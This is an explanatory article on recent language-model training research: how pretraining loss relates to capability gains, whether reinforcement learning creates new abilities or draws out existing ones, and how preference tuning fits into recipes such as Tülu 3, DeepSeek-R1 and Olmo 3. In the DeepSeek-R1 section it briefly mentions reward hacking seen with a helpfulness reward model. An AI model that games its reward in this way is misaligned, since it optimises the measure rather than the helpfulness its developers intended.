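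### About half, in open models

Ivanov ran a broader version of the test on 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than any of the models had seen, corrected for their different ways of splitting text into tokens, and fitted

$$\text{ECI} = \alpha + \beta L + \gamma t$$

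where $L$ is the base model's loss and $t$ is the finished model's release date. The coefficient $\gamma$ is the yearly gain that remains after accounting for the loss. It came out at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so 52% of that pace was available to models whose base got no better.

This is a much smaller share than the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 suggests, because all 19 models were already reasoning models. The fit covers only what came after the jump from ordinary chat models to reasoning models.

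One weakness of the estimate is that the date term includes everything besides loss that improved over time, such as better data and longer thinking. Another is that open models can learn from the outputs of stronger closed models, a source of improvement the leading companies mostly lack. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to those companies.

### Pretraining speeds up again

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. To get these rates, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data, estimating the date where they met as part of the fit.

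METR puts the multiple at about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The drop in loss is easier to determine. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, and an OpenAI model that was still internal that month has a loss of 0.732. Loss changed far less from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, over nearly three years of releases. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) dates the recovery to GPT-5.3 and concludes that until then, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress since 2023 had come almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

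Raschka disputes that pretraining had ever stalled. GPT-4.5 supports his view, since it shows that OpenAI could already lower the loss by early 2025. But the company kept building on GPT-4o, which partly explains the flat stretch in its chart.

The losses of Anthropic's models fell more evenly, from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 0.250 by April 2026. The next table lists the company's models since then, ordered by loss. Anthropic had not released the ones marked internal.

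| Model | Loss of base model | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The score rises 16.4 points from top to bottom. About half of that, 8.3 points, comes from two steps where the loss barely changes: Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, and the August internal model to Fable 5.2. The other half coincides with most of the fall in loss. This is a rough estimate from seven models of different sizes, and the later ones surely had better post-training as well as better base models. Still, it is close to Ivanov's 52%, and it suggests that in 2026 neither pre-training nor post-training accounted for nearly all of the gain.

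### Is the break real?

Ord, whose work on how reinforcement learning scales drew on OpenAI's earlier charts, worries that this chart's shape is a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of held-out text.

The first is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If each new token covers 5% more text, an equally good model will show a loss about 5% higher, because each prediction covers more text. GPT-4's 0.91 would become about 0.96. GPT-4o's 0.904 could then reflect a real improvement, making the flat years less flat than they look. But the change can't explain a steep fall in 2026, long after it happened, and it doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which share a tokenizer.

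The other concern is that OpenAI measured loss on code. Recent models train on more code, so they could get better at predicting it without getting better at much else. Ivanov, who links this criticism to a post by Ord, calculated losses separately on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The three agreed closely, and the 52% figure barely changed whichever one Ivanov used. This supports using code as a yardstick, but it isn't direct evidence about OpenAI's private codebase.

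Anthropic's figures, which METR added to its analysis in December, are the better check because they come from another company's models and a different set of text. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had never flattened out as OpenAI's had. Some of the acceleration is therefore probably real and general, but the factor of seven also reflects how slowly OpenAI's loss was falling before.

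### Faster progress from a smaller share

If SemiAnalysis is right, pretraining's share of computing at the two companies fell to 7% over the same period. The two findings are compatible, because spending on pretraining may still have grown, and loss depends on more than compute.

Better methods matter at least as much as more compute. Kaplan writes that algorithms have improved so quickly that a model's total training compute is now a worse guide to its ability than its loss. Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above $10^{26}$ operations.

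OpenAI may also have been catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, points out that the break coincides with Spud, a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and once it succeeded, it could apply all the research it had accumulated and use much more compute than in its last successful run. gw considers this the leading explanation. If it is right, part of the steep fall came from a backlog of research that OpenAI could clear only once.

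### Capability did not speed up to match

METR found no break at that point in ECI or in its own METR Capability Index. If loss had been the main limit on models' capabilities, a sevenfold acceleration should have shown up in them.

According to Kaplan's figures, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.141 between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. At the rate implied by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, that drop should have added about 50 AECI points. The actual gain was 27.4, including whatever post-training added. That is about 17 points a year, compared with 24 a year between GPT-4o and o3, when the loss hardly changed.

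Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December, in a research note that had less review than METR's reports. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when the loss doesn't change. Neither ECI nor METR's index limits how many tokens a model can use. According to the note, OpenAI's models have relied on better token use and lower loss to different degrees over time. On this account, learning to use long reasoning drove the gains in 2024 and 2025, while better base models accounted for part of the gains in 2026 and the overall pace stayed about the same.

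This fits the figures above, but it is still a hypothesis. A lower loss might also improve scores on these benchmarks less than it used to, or the improvement might appear only as developers work out how to train on top of a stronger base model.

### When capability did speed up

The clearest acceleration in ability came around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew 90% faster after April 2024. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, grew 40% faster from October 2024.

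Epoch AI tested this more carefully in April 2026, using four measures of capability. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to curves that rise towards infinity, to the early part of each record. It then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, which counts against curves that fit only the past data. It repeated the test after adding another data point.

| Measure | What it covers | Acceleration |
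|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks combined | Strong evidence |
| METR time horizon | Length of task completed half the time, mostly in software | Strong evidence |
| Combined mathematics index | Competition and research-level problems | Strong evidence |
| WeirdML V2 | Writing machine learning code in five attempts, without tools | None |

For the three measures that accelerated, two separate lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

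The timing fits the case for post-training, although the estimated break in April 2024 came five months before OpenAI announced o1. An estimate from noisy data can easily be off by that much, but the gap is a reason not to give one model launch all the credit. Epoch AI adds that heavier reinforcement learning, more compute at test time and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another. Their effects are as hard to separate in its curves as in the comparison of equal losses.

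METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI's help with research probably drove much of this, but had no decisive evidence. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), another LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and both speed-ups may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. AI assistance explains this pattern less well because it would have had little to do with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024. However, Anthropic's loss also fell substantially between early 2025 and April 2026, so better pretraining may have helped too.

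Epoch AI is cautious about how far the acceleration extends. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where companies have focused their efforts and a program can check the answer. WeirdML V2 also involves programming, but it gives the model only five submissions and no tools, which is not how companies have been training their agents. That may be why it shows no acceleration, although it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a modest acceleration. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up at all. Epoch AI would like to run the same test on other subjects, but it needs benchmarks that can measure both the weakest and the strongest models of the period.

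## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws out existing ones

GPT-4o and o3 had almost equal pretraining losses but scored 22 points apart on a capability index. Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning changes in such cases. On the elicitation view, the base model can already produce the correct solutions, and training only makes them more likely. On the opposing view, training builds procedures that the base model would almost never produce, no matter how many times someone sampled from it.

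The word "practically" is needed because a language model assigns some probability to every token, and so to every possible solution. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that training can therefore make a solution reachable in practice without making it possible for the first time. Taken literally, the base model could already produce every proof that anyone will ever write, so the disagreement is meaningful only for a fixed number of attempts.

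### Counting attempts with pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has 100 problems. On each attempt, the base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 80 problems and no realistic chance of solving the other 20. After training, the model has a 70% chance on each of 60 problems and never solves the remaining 40.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
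|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 42% |
| 16 | 22.1% | 60% |
| 69 | 60.2% | 60% |
| 256 | 79.5% | 60% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt per problem, but the base model overtakes it when each gets 69 attempts. If training had added new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead even with many attempts.

In practice, researchers draw $n$ attempts at a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

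$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With one correct attempt out of four, pass@2 is $1 - 3/6$, or 50%.

### The crossover

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. It tested Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on six mathematics benchmarks, and other models on programming and on problems with images. The trained models scored higher in every test at k = 1, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points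 higher than its trained version at k = 128.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and followed both measures as training went on.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
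| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but also makes it lose some of them. In their tests on AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on that stronger model's written solutions, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

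The mechanism is plausible, because GRPO can only reinforce solutions that the model samples. Training also makes the model's responses more alike, so the model can stop producing correct solutions that were already rare.

But the table also suggests that some of the loss came from overfitting. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems and by only 3 on new ones. The model seems to have trained on the same 2,000 problems too many times, which is a fault of this run and needn't apply to training on a large and varied set.

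### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts a right answer even when the reasoning is wrong. This makes little difference with one attempt at an AIME problem, which has a thousand possible answers, but a large difference with many attempts. Random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time, and in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version trained from it in *DAPO*, and had a smaller reasoning model check each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. With the stricter count, the trained model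 stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts.

The result did not hold on every benchmark. On MATH-500 and AMC23, which are easier, the base model could already solve the problems properly within a few attempts, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. The count also depends on the judge, which was distilled from a reasoning model and might favour solutions written in that style.

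Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the base model's correct answers were lucky guesses. They checked the successful solutions to the hardest problems by hand and found that for 24 of 25 problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. On AIME the figure was five out of six, though lucky guesses probably explain a good part of the crossover there. They saw the same crossover in programming, where lucky guesses can't explain it because a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests.

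### Longer training

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. *ProRL* (NVIDIA, 2025) argues that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the starting model could not solve even in many attempts. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the recipe. NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 tasks in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep the model's responses varied, NVIDIA sampled at a high temperature, applied a small penalty for drifting from a reference model, and periodically replaced that reference with the latest model. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and by 54.8 points on logic puzzles.

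Wu and colleagues, several of whom work at NVIDIA, then checked the ProRL models question by question, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question on most tasks. The later of the two models solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL training raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both models reached 100%. On a few puzzle types, the earlier ProRL model still scored higher than its starting model at the largest number of attempts tested.

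These counts are weaker evidence against ProRL than they appear. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of problems within 8,192 attempts and the first ProRL model solved 83.3%. Random guessing with that many attempts would score over 99.9%, so the difference is very little evidence about reasoning. The losses outside mathematics, 113 of the 175, are harder to dismiss, though some of those puzzles also have answers short enough to guess. Unlike an ordinary base model, the starting model had been distilled from R1 by DeepSeek, so it had already benefited from a much larger reinforcement learning run.

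*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first concentrates on solutions that already work and only later begins to reach new ones, which could reconcile the results. Wu and colleagues saw the opposite order on two benchmarks, where coverage grew partway through training but ended below its starting level. Longer training can help, but it doesn't reliably expand the range of problems a model can solve.

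### Tasks the base model never solves

The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that researchers invented, because pretraining data can't contain their solutions. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and wrote a new programming language and new puzzles for it. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles from one family. All 12,800 attempts failed, so its average success rate was probably below 0.03%.

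Ordinary GRPO failed because it learns from differences in score between attempts, and every attempt scored zero. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. The model began to improve but soon stalled, with almost no complete solutions. They continued training from there, rewarding only complete solutions again. For about 450 steps the model solved under 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

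The model had learned to do something it practically could not do before, but what it learned did not transfer everywhere. In related experiments on simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and combinations of skills they had learned separately, but did poorly on problems that required an unfamiliar kind of solution.

#### Building shortcuts from known steps

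*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows what such learning can consist of in a controlled setting. The researchers pretrained a small model from scratch on an artificial language of letter replacements, so they knew everything it had seen. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another turn "bc" into "a". The model had to shrink a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, but the harder strings needed more steps than would fit.

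The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final letter, it solved problems of that difficulty within 16 attempts. It did this by merging steps. For example, it went directly from "bae" to "a", a valid shortcut that combines the two rules above, though it had never seen them combined in a single step. Early in training, its successful solutions used mostly the original rules, but merged steps became more common than the original rules after about 12,500 updates.

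Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate its own successful attempts. The model improved faster at first and then levelled off, because imitation copies every step of a success, including invalid ones. GRPO also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that appear mostly in failures.

Pretraining still mattered, because shortcuts appeared only when the pretraining data had contained runs of consecutive shrinking steps. Data with the same number of these steps scattered throughout worked much less well. Abdulsalam and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning builds procedures from components the base model already has.

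They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. On four groups of 40 circuits each, all too long for step-by-step solutions, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts, while the version it was trained from rarely solved any within 1,024. The trained model also used one kind of shortcut that training had never required, and applied it correctly on seven of nine circuits.

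In both experiments, the length limit put the problems out of reach. With a higher limit, the starting models might have solved many of them the slow way. The trained models gained a more compact procedure, which is a real ability but a modest one compared with, say, a new idea in mathematics.

#### Giving the model a first success

Several groups have looked for ways to help models succeed on problems they rarely or never solve. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single AIME problem that it solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the final answer raised the solve rate to 10.2%, while rewarding each of five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. Writing the intermediate rewards requires knowing the solution, so part of the new ability came from the person who designed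 them.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher model instead. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the student could solve in 256 attempts, trained the student on a few worked solutions, and then ran ordinary GRPO. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while GRPO without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

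The help can be brief. In *MInTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a second model interrupted a student model's mathematics solution at most four times, each time replacing a wrong step with a correction of up to 64 tokens. This method outperformed both plain reinforcement learning and distillation.

### Random rewards

In 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. This made people doubt that the reward taught models anything, though other model families did not show the same gains.

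Clay and colleagues reproduced this with random rewards and found that the improvement depended on the training problems as well as the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained on 100 mathematics problems, but when trained on 10,000 varied prompts from ordinary conversations, it improved very little on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another.

They then gave random rewards to OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Training a fine-tuned version with these rewards on 100 mathematics problems cut its GSM8K score from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and instruction following barely changed. Training on varied prompts caused mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following to collapse.

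Clay and colleagues explain that a model samples its most likely responses most often, so random rewards go mostly to those responses. On a narrow set of problems, this makes the model more certain of whatever it already tended to do. Qwen2.5-Math improved because it already tended towards sound mathematical reasoning, whereas the same effect damaged OLMo.

This explanation seems incomplete, since random rewards also penalise common responses more often than rare ones. GRPO's clipping rule may favour common responses overall, because it limits probability increases less for likely tokens than for unlikely ones.

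Either way, the experiments are a reason for caution about gains by Qwen models in mathematics, the combination used in much of the open research on reinforcement learning. Scores there can rise even when the reward carries no information, so researchers need to repeat a run with random rewards and find no such gain before concluding that training taught the model something. The experiments don't show that correct rewards are unnecessary in general, and OLMo's collapse is good evidence that they are needed.

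### What changes in a response

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which words account for the gains from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated solutions with the base model, inserting the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed.

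Replacing only about 4% of the tokens in the base model's output raised accuracy to 18.4%, achieving roughly nine-tenths of the gain from training. Other changes to the output raised it much less.

| Change to the base model's output | Accuracy on one attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word | 13.2% |
| Insert the trained model's token wherever the two disagree | 18.4% |
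| Force "Wait" at fixed points | 4.5% |
| Use the trained model throughout | 19.3% |

The trained model used "Wait" about six times per response, but adding the word by rule more than halved accuracy. Pausing to check helps when something has gone wrong, and training seems to have made the model better at detecting when it has. Most of the useful replacements were ordinary changes of wording rather than reflective words.

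At first sight this supports elicitation, because the base model wrote 96% of every successful solution. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) similarly found that the base model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. Much of the early improvement came from formatting answers correctly, although 2,000 further steps of training brought a modest gain in reasoning.

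But with 256 attempts per problem, Zhang and colleagues' mixed model also solved more problems (67.5%) than either of its parts, the trained model (61.4%) and the base model (61.6%). Only its lead over the trained model is larger than the margin of error. The trained model had therefore learned useful choices that its pass@256 did not reflect, because training had also made its responses too similar, so low coverage after training does not prove that a model learned nothing new.

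### Whether the results carry over to frontier models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. NVIDIA's long run used about a sixth of the chip time of R1-Zero's, itself small by 2026 standards. Yue and colleagues tested single-turn problems and suggested that larger runs and agents interacting with tools might produce different results. Large developers also use the methods that widened coverage in small models, such as partial credit and examples from stronger models.

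By late 2026, frontier models had solved open research problems in mathematics. The solutions could not have been in their pretraining data because nobody had found them yet, and a lucky guess does not produce a long, correct proof.

So the finished models are clearly not limited to solutions that people had already written down. But better pretraining and more computing at test time also helped, so this doesn't settle what reinforcement learning contributed. A developer could investigate this by giving the base model the same problem and many thousands of attempts, but none appears to have published such an experiment for a problem of this kind.

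As a rough calculation, suppose a solution needs 100 correct decisions in a row, and the base model makes each one correctly 90% of the time. It would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the figure to 99%, the model succeeds 37% of the time. For a solution with 1,000 decisions, the base model would need around $10^{46}$ attempts to succeed once, while a model that gets each decision right 99.9% of the time would again succeed 37% of the time.

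The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how both views can be right about the same model. Each decision was well within the base model's ability, and training only made it more reliable. But before training, no realistic amount of sampling would have found the complete solution. Saying that the base model could already do a task means less as the task gets longer, which is one reason to be careful about applying AIME results to agents that work for hours.

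### Is "capability training" the right name?

For most uses, reinforcement learning makes a model more capable. A customer who asks a question gets one answer, so a model that is right 42% of the time is more capable than one that is right 10% of the time, regardless of what either could do in 256 attempts. The exception is work that a program can check, where a company could sample a base model hundreds of times and keep whatever passes. For that work, some of what training adds is a saving in computing. The saving is large on short problems, and on long ones there may be no affordable alternative to training.

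Even if reinforcement learning only draws out abilities the base model already has, it could still greatly improve single-attempt accuracy. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms and found that each trained model's accuracy on one attempt was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

Whether the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve depends on the reward and the training problems. If only correct final answers are rewarded and the model never solves any of the problems, it has nothing to learn from. Easier problems, partial credit or a few worked examples can get training started, and later rounds can build on each new success. A better base model needs less training because it succeeds by chance more often, so developers still have good reason to spend on pretraining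 even if reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model's abilities.

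## Where preference tuning sits in current training recipes

Verifiable rewards improve only what a program can check. DeepSeek post-trained R1-Zero on these rewards alone, and it was far worse at chat than DeepSeek-V3, a conventionally tuned model from the same base. Developers of assistants therefore kept preference tuning, but its place in the pipeline has changed several times since 2024. It has been the main stage after supervised fine-tuning, a short final stage, a warm-up for reinforcement learning, and one of several specialities that developers train separately and then merge.

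### Tülu 3: preference tuning does most of the work

The Allen Institute for AI trained its smallest Tülu 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on about 271,000 preference pairs, and finally RLVR on only about 30,000 prompts. Half of the RLVR prompts were in mathematics and half had checkable formatting instructions. Lambert and colleagues published the model's scores after each stage.

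| Benchmark | SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Safety (six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Average of the full suite | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |

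DPO supplied 4.1 of the 4.5 points the average score gained after supervised fine-tuning. It even raised mathematics scores more than RLVR did. Part of DPO's gain probably came from learning from better models, because most of the pairs contained only responses written by other models. Preference pairs designed for mathematics or code didn't improve the intended scores, but pairs designed for precise instructions did.

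DPO lowered the safety and programming scores. Safety probably fell because the judge rated responses on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, none of which clearly rewards a refusal. On the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, DPO also lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, though RLVR more than made up for this. RLVR supplied about a third of that model's average gain after supervised fine-tuning, a much larger share than on the small model.

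RLVR already used more compute than DPO. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it ran for 65 hours on eight GPUs, while DPO took 10 hours on the same number. The difference comes mostly from RLVR generating text during training. When Lambert and colleagues tried PPO instead of DPO for preference tuning, PPO used about 14 times as much GPU time and scored slightly lower.

### DeepSeek-R1: preference rewards come last

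DeepSeek put reasoning first. *DeepSeek-R1* describes four steps from the base model to the released one:

1. Fine-tune the base model on a few thousand readable solutions. R1-Zero wrote the originals. People rewrote some of them in a conversational style, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the rest by following those examples.
2. Run reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with fixed rules for correctness and a reward for sticking to one language.
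3. Go back to the base model and fine-tune it on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 are correct solutions sampled from the model that step 2 produced, and the other 200,000 cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar work.
4. Run another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness join in only for the last 400.

The third step discards the trained model and keeps its best outputs as teaching material.

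| Benchmark | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (difficult user requests) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Reasoning training in step 2 raised the AIME score by 15 points but did little for chat, and ArenaHard fell by almost four points. The last step added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard, but only 1.7 on AIME. Its first 1,300 training steps used no preference rewards, so the table doesn't isolate their effect. But reasoning training had hardly moved the chat scores before, so the chat gains probably came from the preference rewards and the general instructions introduced with them.

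These chat scores somewhat overstate the method's benefit. DeepSeek labelled its helpfulness data using ArenaHard's instructions for comparing two answers, so it trained the model towards much the same standard as the test applies. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous replies, is a better check. A week after its release, R1 tied for first place there with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

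Preference rewards didn't visibly reduce R1's reasoning ability in those 400 training steps. R1 does score lower than R1-Zero on some hard tests, such as the Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8 against 88.1), but it was already behind after step 1 of the recipe. DeepSeek attributes that early deficit to the small number of examples in step 1. A longer run with preference rewards might have done more harm, given the reward hacking that DeepSeek saw with its helpfulness model.

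### Olmo 3: preference tuning prepares the model for reinforcement learning

In late 2025 the Allen Institute returned to its earlier order of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then RLVR, this time to train a reasoning model. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares several ways of getting from supervised fine-tuning to RLVR and finds that using DPO in between works best.

One of its experiments separates the effect of comparing responses from the effect of imitating good ones. Further fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on only the preferred responses from the DPO data lowered every score the researchers tracked, but using the same responses in DPO, each paired with a rejected one, improved the model. The reason may be that the model could already write about as well as the preferred responses, so imitating them taught it nothing useful. DPO's loss depends on the difference between two responses, and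 learning from that difference can improve the model even when neither response is better than what it would write.

The advantage lasted through reinforcement learning. After DPO, 1,000 steps of RLVR raised the model's average over ten benchmarks from 72.7 to 74.1, while starting RLVR from supervised fine-tuning alone consistently gave worse results. Lambert and colleagues had found a weaker effect with Tülu 3, where both starting points reached the same reward in training but the stronger one usually did better on test problems.

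Used this way, preference tuning is partly capability training. However, the evidence comes from small models, and other developers used different recipes at the time. For example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trains on all its reinforcement learning environments at once and keeps RLHF as a separate stage.

### Many specialists, one student

These recipes train one model through a series of stages, and later stages can damage skills it learned earlier. The alternative is to train on everything at once, but then improving one skill can weaken another. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced a way to avoid both problems, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), for a model with 309 billion parameters.

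In ordinary distillation, a student model imitates text that a teacher model wrote. It therefore never practises recovering from its own mistakes, which the teacher wouldn't make. In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token of it. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, set out the version with several teachers:

1. Fine-tune the base model on a broad set of examples.
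2. Make a copy for each domain, such as mathematics or software, and train it with whatever reinforcement learning suits that domain. These copies become the teachers, and their parameters stay fixed from then on.
3. Take another copy of the fine-tuned model as the student. Give it a prompt and let it write a complete attempt.
4. Send the attempt to the teacher for that prompt's domain. The teacher reads it and returns the probability it would have given each token.
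5. Update the student so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's, then repeat with new prompts.

The loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that RLHF uses for its drift penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\bigg[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_d(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\bigg]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_d$ is the teacher for domain $d$, and $y$ is the student's $T$-token attempt at prompt $x$. At each position $t$, the divergence sums $\pi_\theta(v)\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(v) - \log \pi_d(v)\big)$ over every possible next token $v$. The loss is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities at every position. Because the student's probabilities weight the sum, the loss is highest where the student assigns high probability to tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. Researchers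 call this direction of the divergence the reverse KL.

Summing over the whole vocabulary is expensive, so a cheaper version looks only at the token the student actually wrote. It gives that token the advantage

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_d(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

and the rest of the update works as in other reinforcement learning. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05. The advantage is $\log 0.1 \approx -2.3$, and the token becomes less likely. If the student gave 0.2 and the teacher 0.6, the advantage is about +1.1.

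GRPO gives a 10,000-token solution with one bad step a single score, whereas a teacher model can penalize only that step. Ma and colleagues measured almost no extra time from using a teacher, because it only processes existing text, which chips do much faster than generating new text.

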